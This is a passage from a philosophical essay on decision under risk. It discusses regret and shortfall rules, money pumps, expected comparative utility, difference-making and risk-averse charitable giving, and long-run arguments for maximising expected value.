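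Regret in these theories is a feeling, and it doesn't always match the shortfall. *Regret in Games* (Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Lin, 2026) models it as the gap between what a player gets and what he *believes* he would have got by choosing differently, so it depends on what he finds out afterwards. If Jill prescribes drug A and never learns which of the others was the cure, she may have nothing definite to regret, but John has still missed a full recovery. Someone who wanted only to avoid regret could refuse to look in the other boxes, but that wouldn't help someone who cared about the shortfall itself.

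There may still be a good reason to feel regret. In *Attention and Regret*, Vaeth (2026) finds that regret is the uniquely optimal emotional response to outcomes for motivating an agent to pay attention when deciding. This would justify a tendency to feel regret by its effects, but it wouldn't show that an agent who has already thought as carefully as she can should choose differently because of a shortfall.

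### Going round in circles

The main objection to these rules is that they can make an agent's preferences circular. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be red, white or blue, and three tickets pay as follows.

| | Red | White | Blue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ticket A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Ticket B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Ticket C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each ticket is equally likely to pay 1, 2 or 3, so an expected value maximiser is indifferent between them. Suppose an agent instead compares them two at a time and prefers whichever is more likely to pay more. She prefers A to B because A pays more on red and blue, B to C because B pays more on red and white, and C to A because C pays more on white and blue, so her preferences aren't *transitive*.

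An agent who minimises expected squared shortfall has the opposite cycle of preferences. When she compares A with B, A falls short by 2 on white, so its average squared shortfall is 4/3. B falls short by 1 on red and on blue, so its average is 2/3. She prefers B to A and, by the same arithmetic, C to B and A to C. With *f*(*r*) = *r*<sup>*k*</sup>, any *k* below 1 gives the first cycle, any *k* above 1 gives the second, and only *k* = 1 gives none.

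Even a very slight concern for the best is enough to produce a cycle. Under the rule that adds a fixed penalty *c* for any shortfall, when A is compared with B, A's penalties add up to 2 + *c* and B's to 2 + 2*c*. The agent therefore prefers A, and the first cycle follows however small *c* is. This fits Wilkinson's conclusion that the drawbacks of regret aversion apply to any plausible way of caring partly about what is objectively better.

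Cyclic preferences seem to leave an agent open to a *money pump*, a series of trades that she accepts one by one but that together are sure to cost her money. Suppose the agent who chooses by the probability of being better holds ticket B. A trader offers her A for B and a fee of 0.1. She accepts, because A is still better on red and blue after the fee. The trader then offers her C for A, and then B for C, for another 0.1 each time. She accepts both trades and ends up with the ticket she started with, 0.3 poorer whatever the colour of the ball.

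The simplest reply is that she should look ahead. If she knows all three offers are coming, she can see that accepting the second will lead her to accept the third, which leaves her with B less 0.3. She would rather keep A less 0.1, so she refuses the second offer and the pump stops. However, philosophers such as Johan Gustafsson have designed pumps that work even on agents who reason backwards in this way.

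Another reply concerns what she would choose if all three tickets were available at once. Loomes and Sugden's *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* (1987) extends their theory to choices among more than two options. It shows that, under the extended theory, someone with intransitive pairwise preferences will not get caught in a never-ending cycle, and nobody can pump her into bankruptcy. Under the shortfall rules, when all three tickets are available, each has shortfalls of 0, 1 and 2, so they tie. And if *f* always rises with the shortfall, the agent never picks an option that is worse than another in every state, because its penalty is higher in every state. B less 0.3 is worse than B on every colour, so an agent who still counts B among her options after trading it away has a reason to stop trading.

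Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, gives a more radical reply, that rationality doesn't require transitivity. To someone who cares about shortfalls, getting 2 when the alternative would have paid 1 is a different outcome from getting 2 when it would have paid 3. If outcomes must include everything that matters to the agent, as the convention for decision tables requires, then the A she prefers to B and the A she rejects in favour of C have different outcomes, and she hasn't contradicted herself. But redescribing the outcomes doesn't recover the money she lost, so this reply must be combined with one of the others.

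The replies make the cycles less damaging than they first appear, but another problem remains. An agent who prefers whichever option is more likely to be the better one sometimes prefers a stochastically dominated option, as when she prefers the earlier ticket that paid 2, 3 and 0 to the one that paid 1, 2 and 3. If she chose between two treatments for John in this way, she could give him a worse prospect of recovery because of how the outcomes happen to line up across states.

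### Comparing an option with its best alternative

A shortfall rule gives an option the same score in every state where it is best, whether it wins by a little or by a lot. Robert (2025) thinks this is a mistake. *The Principles of Rational Choice* defends *expected comparative utility* theory, which compares each option, in each state, with the best of the other options. If the option is best, its score in that state is its lead over the runner-up, and otherwise its score is minus its shortfall. The agent averages each option's scores and takes the option with the highest average. One could also use a different point of comparison, such as doing nothing.

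The proof about straight lines shows that the shortfalls on their own would rank the options by expected value, so Robert's rule amounts to maximising *expected value plus expected lead*. With only two options, it always agrees with expected value, because one option's lead is the other's shortfall. It also agrees in Spencer's case, where the middle box scores −1 and each of the others scores −4.5.

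With three or more options, the two can disagree. Suppose a fair coin decides what X, Y and Z are worth.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected value | Robert's score | Robert's score without Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 10 | 0 | 5 | −4.3 | 0.2 |
| Y | 9 | 0 | 4.5 | −5.3 | |
| Z | 0 | 9.6 | 4.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

X has the highest expected value. On heads it beats its best alternative, Y, by 1, and on tails it is 9.6 behind Z, so it scores (1 − 9.6)/2 = −4.3. Z is 10 behind X on heads and 9.6 ahead on tails, so it scores −0.2 and wins. Y is never better than X, and nobody would choose it, but removing it increases X's lead on heads from 1 to 10. X's score then rises to 0.2, and X wins.

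The reversal happens because Z's advantage on tails counts twice, once as X's shortfall and once as Z's lead. X's advantage over Z on heads would also count twice, but Y is close behind X, which removes most of X's lead.

Robert gives a more familiar example, in which Alice is going for a walk and has five ways to dress for weather that is equally likely to be sunny or wet. An umbrella with rain boots is worth 5 in the sun and 8 in the rain, which gives it the highest expected value, 6.5. A poncho with boots is worth 2 and 10, and running shoes with no protection are worth 10 and 2. Each has an expected value of only 6, but beats the next best option by 2 in the weather that suits it, and this raises its score above the umbrella's. So Alice ought to dress entirely for rain or entirely for sun. Robert admits that this may seem counterintuitive and relies on general arguments for the theory.

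The most important argument is that choosing *a* means giving up the best of the other options, so *a*'s *choiceworthiness* (how worthy it is of being chosen) should depend on how much better it is than that option. An option worth 100 seems more worth choosing when the others are worth −100 than when they are worth 99. A shortfall rule scores it 0 in both cases, and would still score it 0 if another option were just as good. Robert objects that such a rule doesn't distinguish an option you must take from one you merely may take.

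This seems right as an account of how much is at stake in a choice. When the agent knows which state she is in, though, she should simply take the best option, whatever the stakes, and Robert agrees. The dispute is over whether to add up the stakes across states and use the total to decide what she should do when she is uncertain. A large lead for Z on tails means that she would lose a lot of value by missing Z on tails, but X's shortfall already includes that loss.

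Robert supports this step with a principle that Wedgwood named after Gandalf. Wedgwood argues that to choose rationally, you need only consider how much better or worse the options are than one another within each state, not whether you are in a nice state or a nasty one. The principle is plausible, but expected value already respects it. If we add 1,000 to every option's value on tails, X still leads Z by 0.2 in expected value, because only the differences within each state affect the ranking.

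Another argument appeals to the long run. By the law of large numbers, someone who repeatedly faces the same kind of choice, and always picks the option with the highest average score on Robert's rule, will almost certainly end up with the highest total score. Robert holds that in the long run an agent ought to care about this total rather than total utility. The claim would be easier to accept if the two never conflicted in such a series, as Robert conjectures without proving it, but X, Y and Z are a counterexample. Over 100,000 fresh tosses, always choosing X yields a total utility of about 500,000 and always choosing Z yields about 480,000, yet Robert's rule favours Z every time. It is hard to see what the agent gains in return for losing 20,000 in utility.

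### Should the rest of the menu matter?

Robert reports an objection from the philosopher Paul Bartha. An assassin is choosing between poison and a dagger, and the target is equally likely to be at any of three venues. The poison is worth 12, 6 and 6 at the three venues and the dagger is worth 3, 12 and 12, so both expected value and Robert's rule favour the dagger. The assassin then notices that he also has a slightly bigger dagger, which is just as good at two of the venues but a little awkward at the other, where it is worth 11 instead of 12. On Robert's rule he must now switch to the poison. Bartha calls this absurd. Robert replies that it seems absurd only because we are thinking about which option the assassin should *prefer*, which is still the dagger, and not about which is worthy of being chosen. But if we accept this reply, we must also accept that the assassin can know he rationally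 prefers the dagger, be free to take it, and still be required to take the poison.

Robert has a better answer to a related problem, in which one option becomes two because the agent could press the same button with either hand. Robert follows Gustafsson's proposal to describe every option in full detail, so that each button has a left-handed and a right-handed version. This stops the agent from splitting one option and leaving the others whole. But it could also make the theory redundant, because most everyday acts can be done in two equally good ways. If every option has an equally good twin, no option ever has a lead, and Robert's rule ranks options exactly as expected value does. With twins for X, Y and Z, X scores −4.8 and Z scores −5, so X wins again.

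Someone could also exploit the rule by adding invented options to the menu. Robert proposes ignoring outcomes with extremely small probabilities, which would rule out far-fetched inventions but not a dagger that is actually in the kit. Robert also argues that an agent who follows the theory can't be money-pumped, because a money pump works on choices that follow the agent's preferences, and hers follow choiceworthiness instead. But a trader needs only her choices, whatever they are based on. Suppose she holds Z and is offered X for a fee of 0.1, with nothing else on the menu. She accepts. The trader then offers to swap Z back for X, again for 0.1, and adds Y to the menu at the same price. Under Robert's rule she now chooses Z, by −0.3 to −4.2, so she ends up with Z again after paying 0.2 in fees.

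People's actual choices do depend on options they would never take. In *Regret Theory Predicts Decoy Effects in Risky and Multi-attribute Choice*, Walls, Howes and Lewis show that regret theory predicts several such effects. One is the attraction effect, in which adding an option clearly worse than one of the others makes that other option more popular. Robert's rule has the reverse effect here, since adding Y makes X lose.

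A rational choice may still depend on the menu. Spencer discusses a condition called Alpha, which says that a permissible option remains permissible when other options are removed. Similarly, the tallest person in a room is still the tallest after someone else leaves. Spencer rejects Alpha because of cases involving predictors, but also thinks that anyone who proposes a menu-dependent measure must explain why a rational agent should maximise that particular quantity if the realisation of value is all that fundamentally matters. This becomes harder to explain as the quantity gets more complicated.

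The shortfall rules violate Alpha too, but their violation is easier to defend. In the three-box case with *k* at 0.2, the agent is willing to gamble on the right-hand box. If the left-hand box is removed, the middle box is no longer certain to fall short, because it is the best one left if the $10 was in the left-hand box. The middle box now scores 0.5 and the right-hand box about 0.78, so she should no longer gamble. The left-hand box mattered to her because it might have been the best. Adding Y to X and Z, or adding the second dagger, makes no difference to any shortfall rule, because neither addition is ever better than everything else on the menu. An agent who cares how far she falls short of the best can reasonably let her choice depend on what the best would have been, and this is the only way the other options can affect a shortfall rule.

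## The donor who wants to make a difference

Shortfall rules compare an option with the best one available. People who give to charity often instead compare what happened with what would have happened if they had done nothing.

Suppose a lorry is about to take food to a village by the north road. The donor who paid for the food can leave the plan alone or switch the lorry to the south road. A flood is about to close one of the roads, and each is equally likely to be closed. The food has a value of 1 if it arrives.

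| | Flood closes the south road (credence 0.5) | Flood closes the north road (credence 0.5) | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the plan alone | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Switch roads | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Difference made by switching | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The village has an even chance of getting the food whether or not the donor switches. But switching makes things either better by 1 or worse by 1, while leaving the plan alone is certain to make no difference. Suppose she gives any harm she does one and a half times the weight of an equal amount of good. Switching then has an expected value of (1 − 1.5)/2 = −0.25, so she leaves the plan alone.

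Now suppose the south road is quicker, so food arriving that way is fresher and worth 1.1. Switching still averages (1.1 − 1.5)/2 = −0.2, so she still does nothing. Yet switching stochastically dominates leaving the plan alone, because it gives the village the same chance of food and better food if it comes.

### When the baseline cancels out

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, say that someone has *difference-making preferences* if she prefers A to B just when, and because, she makes a bigger difference to how good things are by choosing A. This could mean wanting to be the direct cause of something good. In one example, Jacinta jumps into a pond to save a child before Abdullah can, although he would be the better rescuer, so she clearly isn't thinking only of the child. Greaves and colleagues focus on a more plausible meaning, in which the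 difference an act makes is the value of its outcome minus the value of the outcome if the agent had done nothing.

This measure can still lead to odd hopes. Suppose Jon is about to help after a landslide. If it is severe, he will save 6 people and 14 will die. If it is mild, he will save 2 people and 1 will die. If he always prefers to make a bigger difference, he must hope it is severe. But he can't affect how severe it is, and he should help either way, so this hope doesn't make him act badly.

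Uncertainty also causes no trouble if the donor is *risk-neutral*, meaning that she maximises the expected difference she makes. An option's expected difference is its expected value minus the expected value of doing nothing. The expected value of doing nothing is the same whichever option she is assessing, so, as with linear shortfalls, she ranks her options by expected value.

The donor can even be cautious about how good the world is. Let *u* be an increasing function that gives extra weight to avoiding bad outcomes, and let *V*(*a*, *s*) and *V*(0, *s*) be the values of option *a* and of doing nothing in state *s*. If she maximises the expected value of *u*(*V*(*a*, *s*)) − *u*(*V*(0, *s*)), the baseline again doesn't affect how she ranks her options, because the expected value of the second term is the same for all of them. The baseline can affect her ranking only if she applies a curved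 function to the difference itself, as in *u*(*V*(*a*, *s*) − *V*(0, *s*)). She is then averse to risk in the difference she makes, and her preferences can differ from those of someone who wants the world to be better.

### Splitting a donation

Greaves and colleagues think this attitude explains two preferences that are common among donors, though their evidence for how common they are is anecdotal. Suppose Mustafa has $1,000 to give to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, or the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats children for parasitic worms. He thinks each has a 50 per cent chance of doing no net good in the long run, and that the malaria charity does slightly more good on average. Many people in his position would split the money, which cuts the chance of doing no good to perhaps 25 per cent.

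Suppose that $1,000 does 4.4 units of good if bed nets work and 4 if deworming works, that half the money does half as much, and that the two charities' chances of working are independent. Giving everything to the malaria charity has an expected value of 2.2 and splitting has 2.1, so a risk-neutral donor doesn't split. But suppose Mustafa values the difference he makes at its square root, so that each extra unit of good matters less to him than the last. Splitting then scores about 1.24 and giving everything to the malaria charity about 1.05, so he prefers to split.

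He can't justify this by being cautious about how good the *world* is. Suppose the rest of the world contains 10,000 units of value, and he takes the square root of the total instead. His donation changes that total so little that the square root is almost a straight line over that range, so the malaria charity comes out ahead again.

The other preference is about which cause to support. Evie accepts that preventing human extinction would be extraordinarily valuable, and that giving her $1,000 to this cause has the highest expected value. But the chance that her money would make the difference is perhaps one in a trillion trillion. She would rather fund a health charity that will probably do a modest amount of good, again because she wants to avoid the risk that *her* money does nothing.

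### Why it isn't pure benevolence

Greaves and colleagues say that a purely benevolent person prefers one thing to another exactly when the first is better. To test whether aversion to risk in the difference one makes meets this standard, they use a coin toss in which *x* is some small positive amount.

| | Heads | Tails | Difference on heads | Difference on tails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
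| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + *x* | 0 | 20 + *x* |

A donor who averages the square roots of the differences prefers A unless *x* is more than 20. But an option C, worth 10 on heads and 20 on tails, would offer the same even chance of 10 or 20 as A, so a benevolent person should be indifferent between A and C. B is as good as C on heads and better on tails, so she should prefer B to C, and therefore B to A.

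The step from A to C relies on stochasticism, the axiom in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that only outcomes and their probabilities matter. A defender of the donor can reject it. The donor never chooses an option that is worse in every state, and she may see a real distinction between good she does and good that would have happened anyway. This makes her consistent, but the defender must concede that she cares about something other than how good the world is.

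*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2018) shows that the same conflict can arise when what the donor's gift achieves is unrelated to how well things go without her. It therefore doesn't depend on the coin toss, which decides both and may look contrived. Suppose one gift saves one life for certain and another has an even chance of saving three or none. Considered alone, neither stochastically dominates the other. Suppose also that the donor is very unsure about the value of everything else in the world, and let *t* be any target for the total value. Only the risky gift reaches the target if it succeeds and the rest of the world is worth between *t* − 3 and *t* − 1. Only the safe gift reaches it if the risky one would have failed and the rest is worth between *t* − 1 and *t*. The range that favours the risky gift is twice as wide, so the rest of the world is at least as likely to fall in that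 range as in the other, provided that the donor's probability density for its value never more than doubles over a distance of three. The risky gift then stochastically dominates the safe one, because it is at least as likely to reach any target.

Tarsney proves more generally that, with enough background uncertainty, the option with the higher expected value comes to dominate. Dominance is harder to achieve when that option's advantage depends on a tiny chance of a huge payoff. The result therefore counts more strongly against Mustafa's decision to split than against Evie's decision to fund health.

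### Donors who defeat each other

A group can also do worse when each donor is averse to risk in the difference they make themselves. Greaves, in a talk also called *On the desire to make a difference*, imagines two donors who each choose between a safe project that saves two lives and a risky one that saves either five or none. A single coin toss decides both risky projects, so that exactly one of them succeeds. If both donors choose the safe project, they save four people. If both choose the risky one, they save five for certain. But a donor who averages the square roots of the lives saved scores the safe project at 1.41 and the risky one at 1.12, so two such donors would both choose the safe project and save one fewer person.

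Benevolent people can also fail as a group, as when two friends miss each other at lunch because each guessed wrong about where the other would go. Greaves and colleagues blame the false beliefs in that case, but in the donor case they can blame only the preferences. They also prove that people who maximise expected utility with the same credences and the same utilities can always avoid such a result. The combination of choices with the highest expected utility is stable, since nobody can improve on it by changing only her own choice.

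This argument is less secure than the one from stochastic dominance, because two people who care only about how good the outcome is, but differ in how cautious they are, can also end up with an outcome certainly worse than another they could have reached. Greaves and colleagues reply that benevolence may require one particular attitude to risk, or that we should treat this as a failure to coordinate attitudes. Either reply needs a further premise about benevolence.

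The group argument does extend to *ambiguity aversion*, which is a preference for bets whose probabilities are known. Suppose two donors know that one urn holds equal numbers of black and red balls, but know only that the chance of drawing black from a second urn is between 0.4 and 0.6. One ball is drawn from each urn. One donor wins on black and the other on red, and each chooses which urn to bet on. A win saves 10 lives with the known urn and the equivalent of 10.5 with the unknown one. The unknown urn gives each donor an expected value of between 4.2 and 6.3, against 5 for the known urn. If each donor averages the two extremes and gives the lower one a weight of more than about 0.62, both choose the known urn and together save 10 lives for certain. If both had chosen the unknown urn, they would have saved the equivalent of 10.5 for certain. However, ambiguity aversion about the difference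 one makes oneself need not violate stochastic dominance, so the case against it is weaker.

### Which baseline, and whose difference?

If the charity had planned to send the lorry by the south road, the donor would have stuck with that. So her choice depends on which road the charity happened to pick first. We could avoid a fixed baseline, such as the charity's original plan, by comparing options in pairs, but Greaves and colleagues note that a risk-averse donor's comparisons would then be cyclical.

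Favouring the default can also stop her from doing anything. Suppose a gift saves one life and also changes distant events unpredictably, with even odds of making them 100 better or 100 worse. The prospect for those events is no worse than before, so the gift is a clear improvement. But a donor who weighs harms one and a half times as heavily as benefits values it at (101 − 1.5 × 99)/2 = −23.75, so she doesn't give.

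A better version of the view would give less than proportional weight to both large gains and large losses. If a harm of any size exactly offsets a gain of the same size, the donor makes the gift and sends the lorry by the quicker road. She can still prefer to split her donations. But the change doesn't help with the coin toss, where neither A nor B does any harm and she still picks A.

We also have to decide which of her acts to count together. Suppose that every month she can do 1 unit of good for certain or take an even chance of doing 2.5 or nothing. If she judges each month separately, she should take the certain unit, because half the square root of 2.5 is about 0.79, which is less than 1. If she judges 100 months together, she should gamble every month, because the certain option gives 100 units, with a square root of 10, while independent gambles give about 125, with a square root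 of about 11.2.

The two donors with the coin would both take the risk if they cared about the difference they made together. Greaves and colleagues ask why the group should include only those two rather than everyone, and suspect that this reasoning leads back to ordinary benevolence.

A donor knows far more about what her gift will do than about the total value of the world, which gives her a practical reason to think in terms of differences. This doesn't justify the attitude, though, because she can maximise the expected difference using only what she knows about differences, and this ranks her options exactly as expected total value would.

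### Caution about the world

In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak (2023) instead applies caution to outcomes for the world. Her donor wants the best gamble for the world, but need not weight outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. The donor starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the value of each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. If she is risk-avoidant, the function might square the probability.

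Suppose she has $200 to give, and charities A and B each have an even chance, independent of each other, of doing 1 or 2 units of good per $100. Giving everything to A does at least 2 units and has an even chance of doing 2 more, so it scores 2 + 0.5² × 2 = 2.5. Splitting the money equally does at least 2 units, with a 0.75 chance of doing at least 3 and a 0.25 chance of doing 4, so it scores 2 + 0.75² + 0.25² = 2.625. Both options have an expected value of 3, but she prefers to split.

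This calculation assumes that the rest of the world is *flat*, meaning that its value is fixed. If it isn't flat, splitting may not be the best hedge. If Charity A's vitamins might protect people against a disease that may already be spreading, giving everything to A works as insurance. If other people are already giving heavily to A, the donor can reduce the overall risk by giving everything to B. If the rest of the world is uncertain enough, Tarsney's result applies and she should follow expected value. Buchak observes that caring about the difference one's own money makes assumes a flat world by definition. This may explain why people split even small donations.

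On extinction, caution about how the world turns out can favour the opposite of Evie's choice. Buchak compares three programmes in a world that could turn out to be worth −100, 0 or 100. A steady programme adds about 1 in the middle case, insurance moves a 0.01 probability from −100 to 0, and a lottery ticket moves a 0.01 probability from 0 to 100. All three have the same expected value. A risk-avoidant donor ranks insurance first, the steady programme second and the lottery ticket last, and a risk-seeking donor reverses that order. Neither puts the steady programme first, but an ambiguity-averse donor can, because nobody knows exactly how far the other two programmes would change the probabilities.

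These rankings assume that extinction is the worst case. In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2024) discusses Richard Pettigrew's argument that a utilitarian who must be very cautious on behalf of future people should favour extinction, since survival could go terribly wrong. Mogensen replies that respecting people's attitudes to risk means judging a gamble by how good it is for each of them, which makes no sense for people who would exist in only some of its outcomes.

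### What happens to the ranking of causes

Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* applies several of these attitudes to estimates for real and hypothetical projects. One model uses Buchak's formula but counts only the difference a project makes. Another counts a lower probability of catastrophe as a difference in itself, and includes aversion to ambiguity about how much the project lowers that probability. A third applies Buchak's formula to the state of the world. The scores below give value per $1,000 as powers of ten, so 3 means at least 1,000 units and a negative score means worse than doing nothing. Units vary between columns, so only comparisons within a column are reliable.

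| | Risk-neutral | Averse to making no difference or doing harm | Strongly averse to ambiguity about the difference | Averse to the worst states of the world |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risky project against existential risk | 5 | −5 | −5 | 4 |
| Conservative project against existential risk | 4 | −3 | 4 | 3 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

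The effects of the two existential-risk projects here last 10,000 to 100,000 years. The risky one stays at the top of the ranking under caution about the world, but falls to the bottom under either kind of caution about differences, partly because it might backfire. A donor who cares about making a difference also has to decide whether lowering the probability of a catastrophe counts as one. The conservative project does well if it does, but falls below zero if only an averted catastrophe counts.

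These reversals don't require extreme caution. A risk-neutral donor would choose any chance above 1 per cent of saving 1,000 people over saving 10 for certain. According to Rethink Priorities, a donor who requires a chance of at least 3 per cent would not want to fund any of the existential-risk projects it modelled. Similar effects occur within a single cause. A campaign for road safety laws with about a 24 per cent chance of success has roughly the same expected value as the malaria charity, but even low-to-moderate caution about making no difference at least halves the campaign's value relative to the charity's. Many of the inputs are guesses, so the size of the reversals is more informative than the exact scores.

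### Wanting to have done good

Greaves and colleagues suspect that people who are cautious in this way really want their own lives to be meaningful. They find this motive dubious if the meaning is supposed to come from benevolence. But the caution needn't be self-centred. Someone might object to a stranger spending millions on insects that almost certainly feel nothing, because the money will probably achieve nothing. The objector cares about how other people's acts relate to their results, not just about how good the results are.

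A donor's wish for her act to have done good resembles a concern for the objectively best, because it is about what actually happens and good evidence alone can't satisfy it. In any one state, the option that makes the biggest difference is also the objectively best option, because we subtract the same baseline from the value of every option. If the donor is risk-neutral, her wish leads to the same choices as wanting as much value as possible.

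But once she is averse to risk in the difference she makes, her wish to make a difference conflicts with caring about what is objectively best. When the south road is quicker, leaving the lorry alone falls short of the best by 1.1 if the flood closes the north road, and switching it to the south road falls short by 1 if the flood closes that road. Any penalty that rises with the shortfall therefore favours switching. The cautious donor leaves the lorry alone because she counts missing a chance to do good as making no difference.

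We can't tell from Mustafa's choice which concern he has. If he squares his shortfalls, the average is about 2.2 for splitting and 4 for giving everything to the malaria charity, so he would split even if he minded falling far short of the best. We can learn more from Evie's choice. If she funds the health charity and her $1,000 would have prevented extinction, she falls short of the best by almost the whole value of humanity's future. Squaring that shortfall would give her even more reason to fund extinction prevention than expected value does.

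## Saving ten lives or gambling on twelve hundred

Evie turned down a long shot because she wanted her own money to do some good. People without that wish can also hesitate to take a long shot. Suppose a rescue coordinator can send her only ship to one of two islands. She has a 99 per cent chance of reaching the first, where 10 people are in danger, and a 1 per cent chance of reaching the second, where 1,200 are. The two chances are independent. Going to the first island saves 9.9 people on average, and going to the second saves 12. If she maximises expected value, she goes to the second island, with a 99 per cent chance of saving nobody.

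If she just wants to pick the option with the best actual outcome, that gives her no reason to do this. The second island is the better choice only if the ship would get there, so she should go to the first. Here the rule favours caution, although it made Jill reckless. If she wants to save as many people as possible, the 1,200 should count for more than the 10, but it doesn't follow that she should multiply each number by its exact probability. The standard axioms don't require this either, and Tarsney points out that they even allow her to prefer a 0.51 chance of saving 10 people to a 0.5 chance of saving 1,000.

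### What repetition does

The traditional answer is based on what happens in the long run. Suppose the coordinator faces this choice repeatedly, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently.

| Number of choices | Expected total, always safe | Expected total, always gambling | Probability that gambling saves more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.9 | 12 | 1% |
| 100 | 990 | 1,200 | 63% |
| 200 | 1,980 | 2,400 | 60% |
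| 1,000 | 9,900 | 12,000 | 67% |
| 10,000 | 99,000 | 120,000 | 96% |

The probability dips at 200 choices because beating 200 safe rescues takes two wins, while beating 100 takes only one. After that it generally rises because of the *law of large numbers*. Under this law, the average result becomes more likely to be close to the expected value as the number of independent repetitions grows. Over *n* choices, gambling has an expected lead of 2.1*n* lives, while the standard deviation of its total (a measure of how far the total typically strays from its average) is only about 119√*n*. After 1,000 choices the lead is 2,100 and the standard deviation is about 3,800. After 10,000 choices they are 21,000 and about 12,000, so gambling rarely saves fewer lives overall than the safe rescues.

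This gives her a reason to gamble if she wants a large total, but not if she only wants the best option. In the best sequence of 1,000 choices, she gambles whenever the gamble would pay off and plays safe otherwise. Always playing safe has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of being that sequence, but every other sequence has an even smaller chance. Someone who always picks the option most likely to be best would therefore play safe every time, even if she chose the whole sequence at once.

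The law also has limits, since it doesn't apply to a single choice and even 10,000 choices may be too few. Suppose the gamble were a one-in-a-million chance of saving 12 million people, which also saves 12 on average. After 10,000 choices, the probability that gambling had saved more would be only 1 per cent. The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that we live once and make too few decisions for such gambles to average out. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, replies that this may matter when only our own lives are at stake, but that how well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless people.

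That reply works only if the gambles' risks are independent. If all 10,000 gambles depended on whether the same ship design was seaworthy, they would all succeed or all fail, and gambling would still have a 1 per cent chance of doing better. Even if the correlation between each pair of gambles were only 0.01, then however many choices there were, the standard deviation of the average result would never fall below about 12 lives per choice, which is far more than the lead of 2.1. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, notes that long-run arguments don't extend to uncertainty about which moral theory is true, because the answer doesn't vary from one choice to the next.

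The law also requires the gamble to have a finite expected value. Some heavy-tailed probability distributions make extreme results so likely that they have no expected value. One example is the Cauchy distribution, where the average of 10,000 independent draws is as unpredictable as a single draw. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that our evidence about humanity's future plausibly supports a distribution like this. If it does, no real option is ever better than any other when we compare them by expected value alone.

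### Choosing the series you prefer

Zhao accepts that a cautious person can rationally play safe in a single case. Telling her that a bad total over many choices is *unlikely* may not move her either, since she gives bad results extra weight. Zhao therefore starts from the person's own preferences about whole series of choices. The choices needn't be alike, but they must be independent, and none may have stakes that far outweigh the rest. Zhao uses a theorem by Stephen Ross to argue that if the series is long enough, a cautious person will prefer always taking the option with the higher expected value, unless she is extraordinarily averse to risk. Someone that averse might accept a certain loss of $5 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10.

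We can test this on a coordinator who values the total number of lives saved at its square root. In a single choice, the first island (playing safe) scores about 3.1 and the second (gambling) about 0.35. Over 100 choices, she still prefers to play safe every time. Over 300, she prefers to gamble every time, because that scores about 56.5 and always playing safe scores about 54.5.

It remains to show that a coordinator's preference about the whole series should govern each choice within it. A coordinator who follows Buchak's rule might square the probability of doing at least a given amount of good. For one choice, the first island, the safe option, scores about 9.8, and gambling on the second scores 0.12. For 10,000 choices, always gambling scores about 113,000 and always playing safe about 99,000. When she reaches the last choice, the earlier results are fixed, so she faces a single choice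 and plays safe. Foreseeing this, she also plays safe in the second-to-last choice, and so on back to the first. She ends up with the series she likes less, although nothing stopped her from gambling every time.

Zhao's solution is *resolute choice*: adopting the plan whose overall prospect you prefer and sticking to it, even when you would prefer to deviate if you considered a particular choice alone. In Zhao's version for groups, each person follows the rule that would have the most preferable prospect if everyone followed it.

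Zhao observes that, within expected utility theory, nobody can prefer the safe option however the other choices turn out and also prefer the risky series. Someone who always preferred the safe option could replace the gambles with safe rescues one at a time and count each replacement as an improvement, so she would have to prefer the safe series. The coordinator who uses square roots already prefers to gamble on this choice if the others will save more than about 1,150 people whatever she does now. She therefore needs no resolution if she counts enough of the good that happens elsewhere, whereas the agent who follows Buchak's rule does need it.

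The plan is hardest to justify near the end of a life. An old woman with three such choices left has no long run ahead of her, while a young woman facing the same islands may have one. Zhao concedes that the argument doesn't oblige the old woman to gamble if she is only now forming a plan. If she adopted a plan long ago, Zhao thinks she should keep to it, because seeing yourself as one person over time involves letting your long-term preferences guide you. But hardly anyone faces thousands of choices about 1,200 lives. In an ordinary life, the stakes of one such choice would far outweigh those of all the others, so the theorem wouldn't apply.

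This leaves the version for groups. A coordinator might object that playing safe herself won't change what anyone else does. Zhao answers that the coordinator would be exempting herself from a rule she wants everyone to follow, and so failing to treat others as equals. But such an exemption is usually unfair because the person gains while others bear the burden, and a coordinator who sails to the first island to save 10 strangers gains nothing.

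### Everyone's chance of rescue

Kowalczyk's argument in *Saving Fanaticism* also uses two islands but needs no series. Suppose the coordinator knows the names of all 1,210 people but has no idea who is on which island. Each person has a 10/1,210 chance of being on the first island and a 1,200/1,210 chance of being on the second. If she sails to the first, each person's chance of rescue is 9.9/1,210, or about 0.82 per cent. If she sails to the second, it is 12/1,210, or about 0.99 per cent. Sailing to the second island gives everyone a better chance of living, so it seems better to go there.

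Now suppose she finds the list showing who is where. For any given weather, the same number of people survive as before, and only their identities differ. If it doesn't matter morally which people she saves, each option is as good as it was without the list, so the second island is still better. The same reasoning works for any numbers, as long as the gamble saves more people on average.

The argument is powerful because a cautious coordinator who values totals at their square roots must say that going to the second island is worse, although it gives everyone a better chance of survival. She might reply that the 1,210 people's chances are not independent, so going there raises the chance that they all die from 1 per cent to 99 per cent. But it is hard to see for whose sake she is being cautious, when they would all want her to go there.

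### Avoiding dominated options

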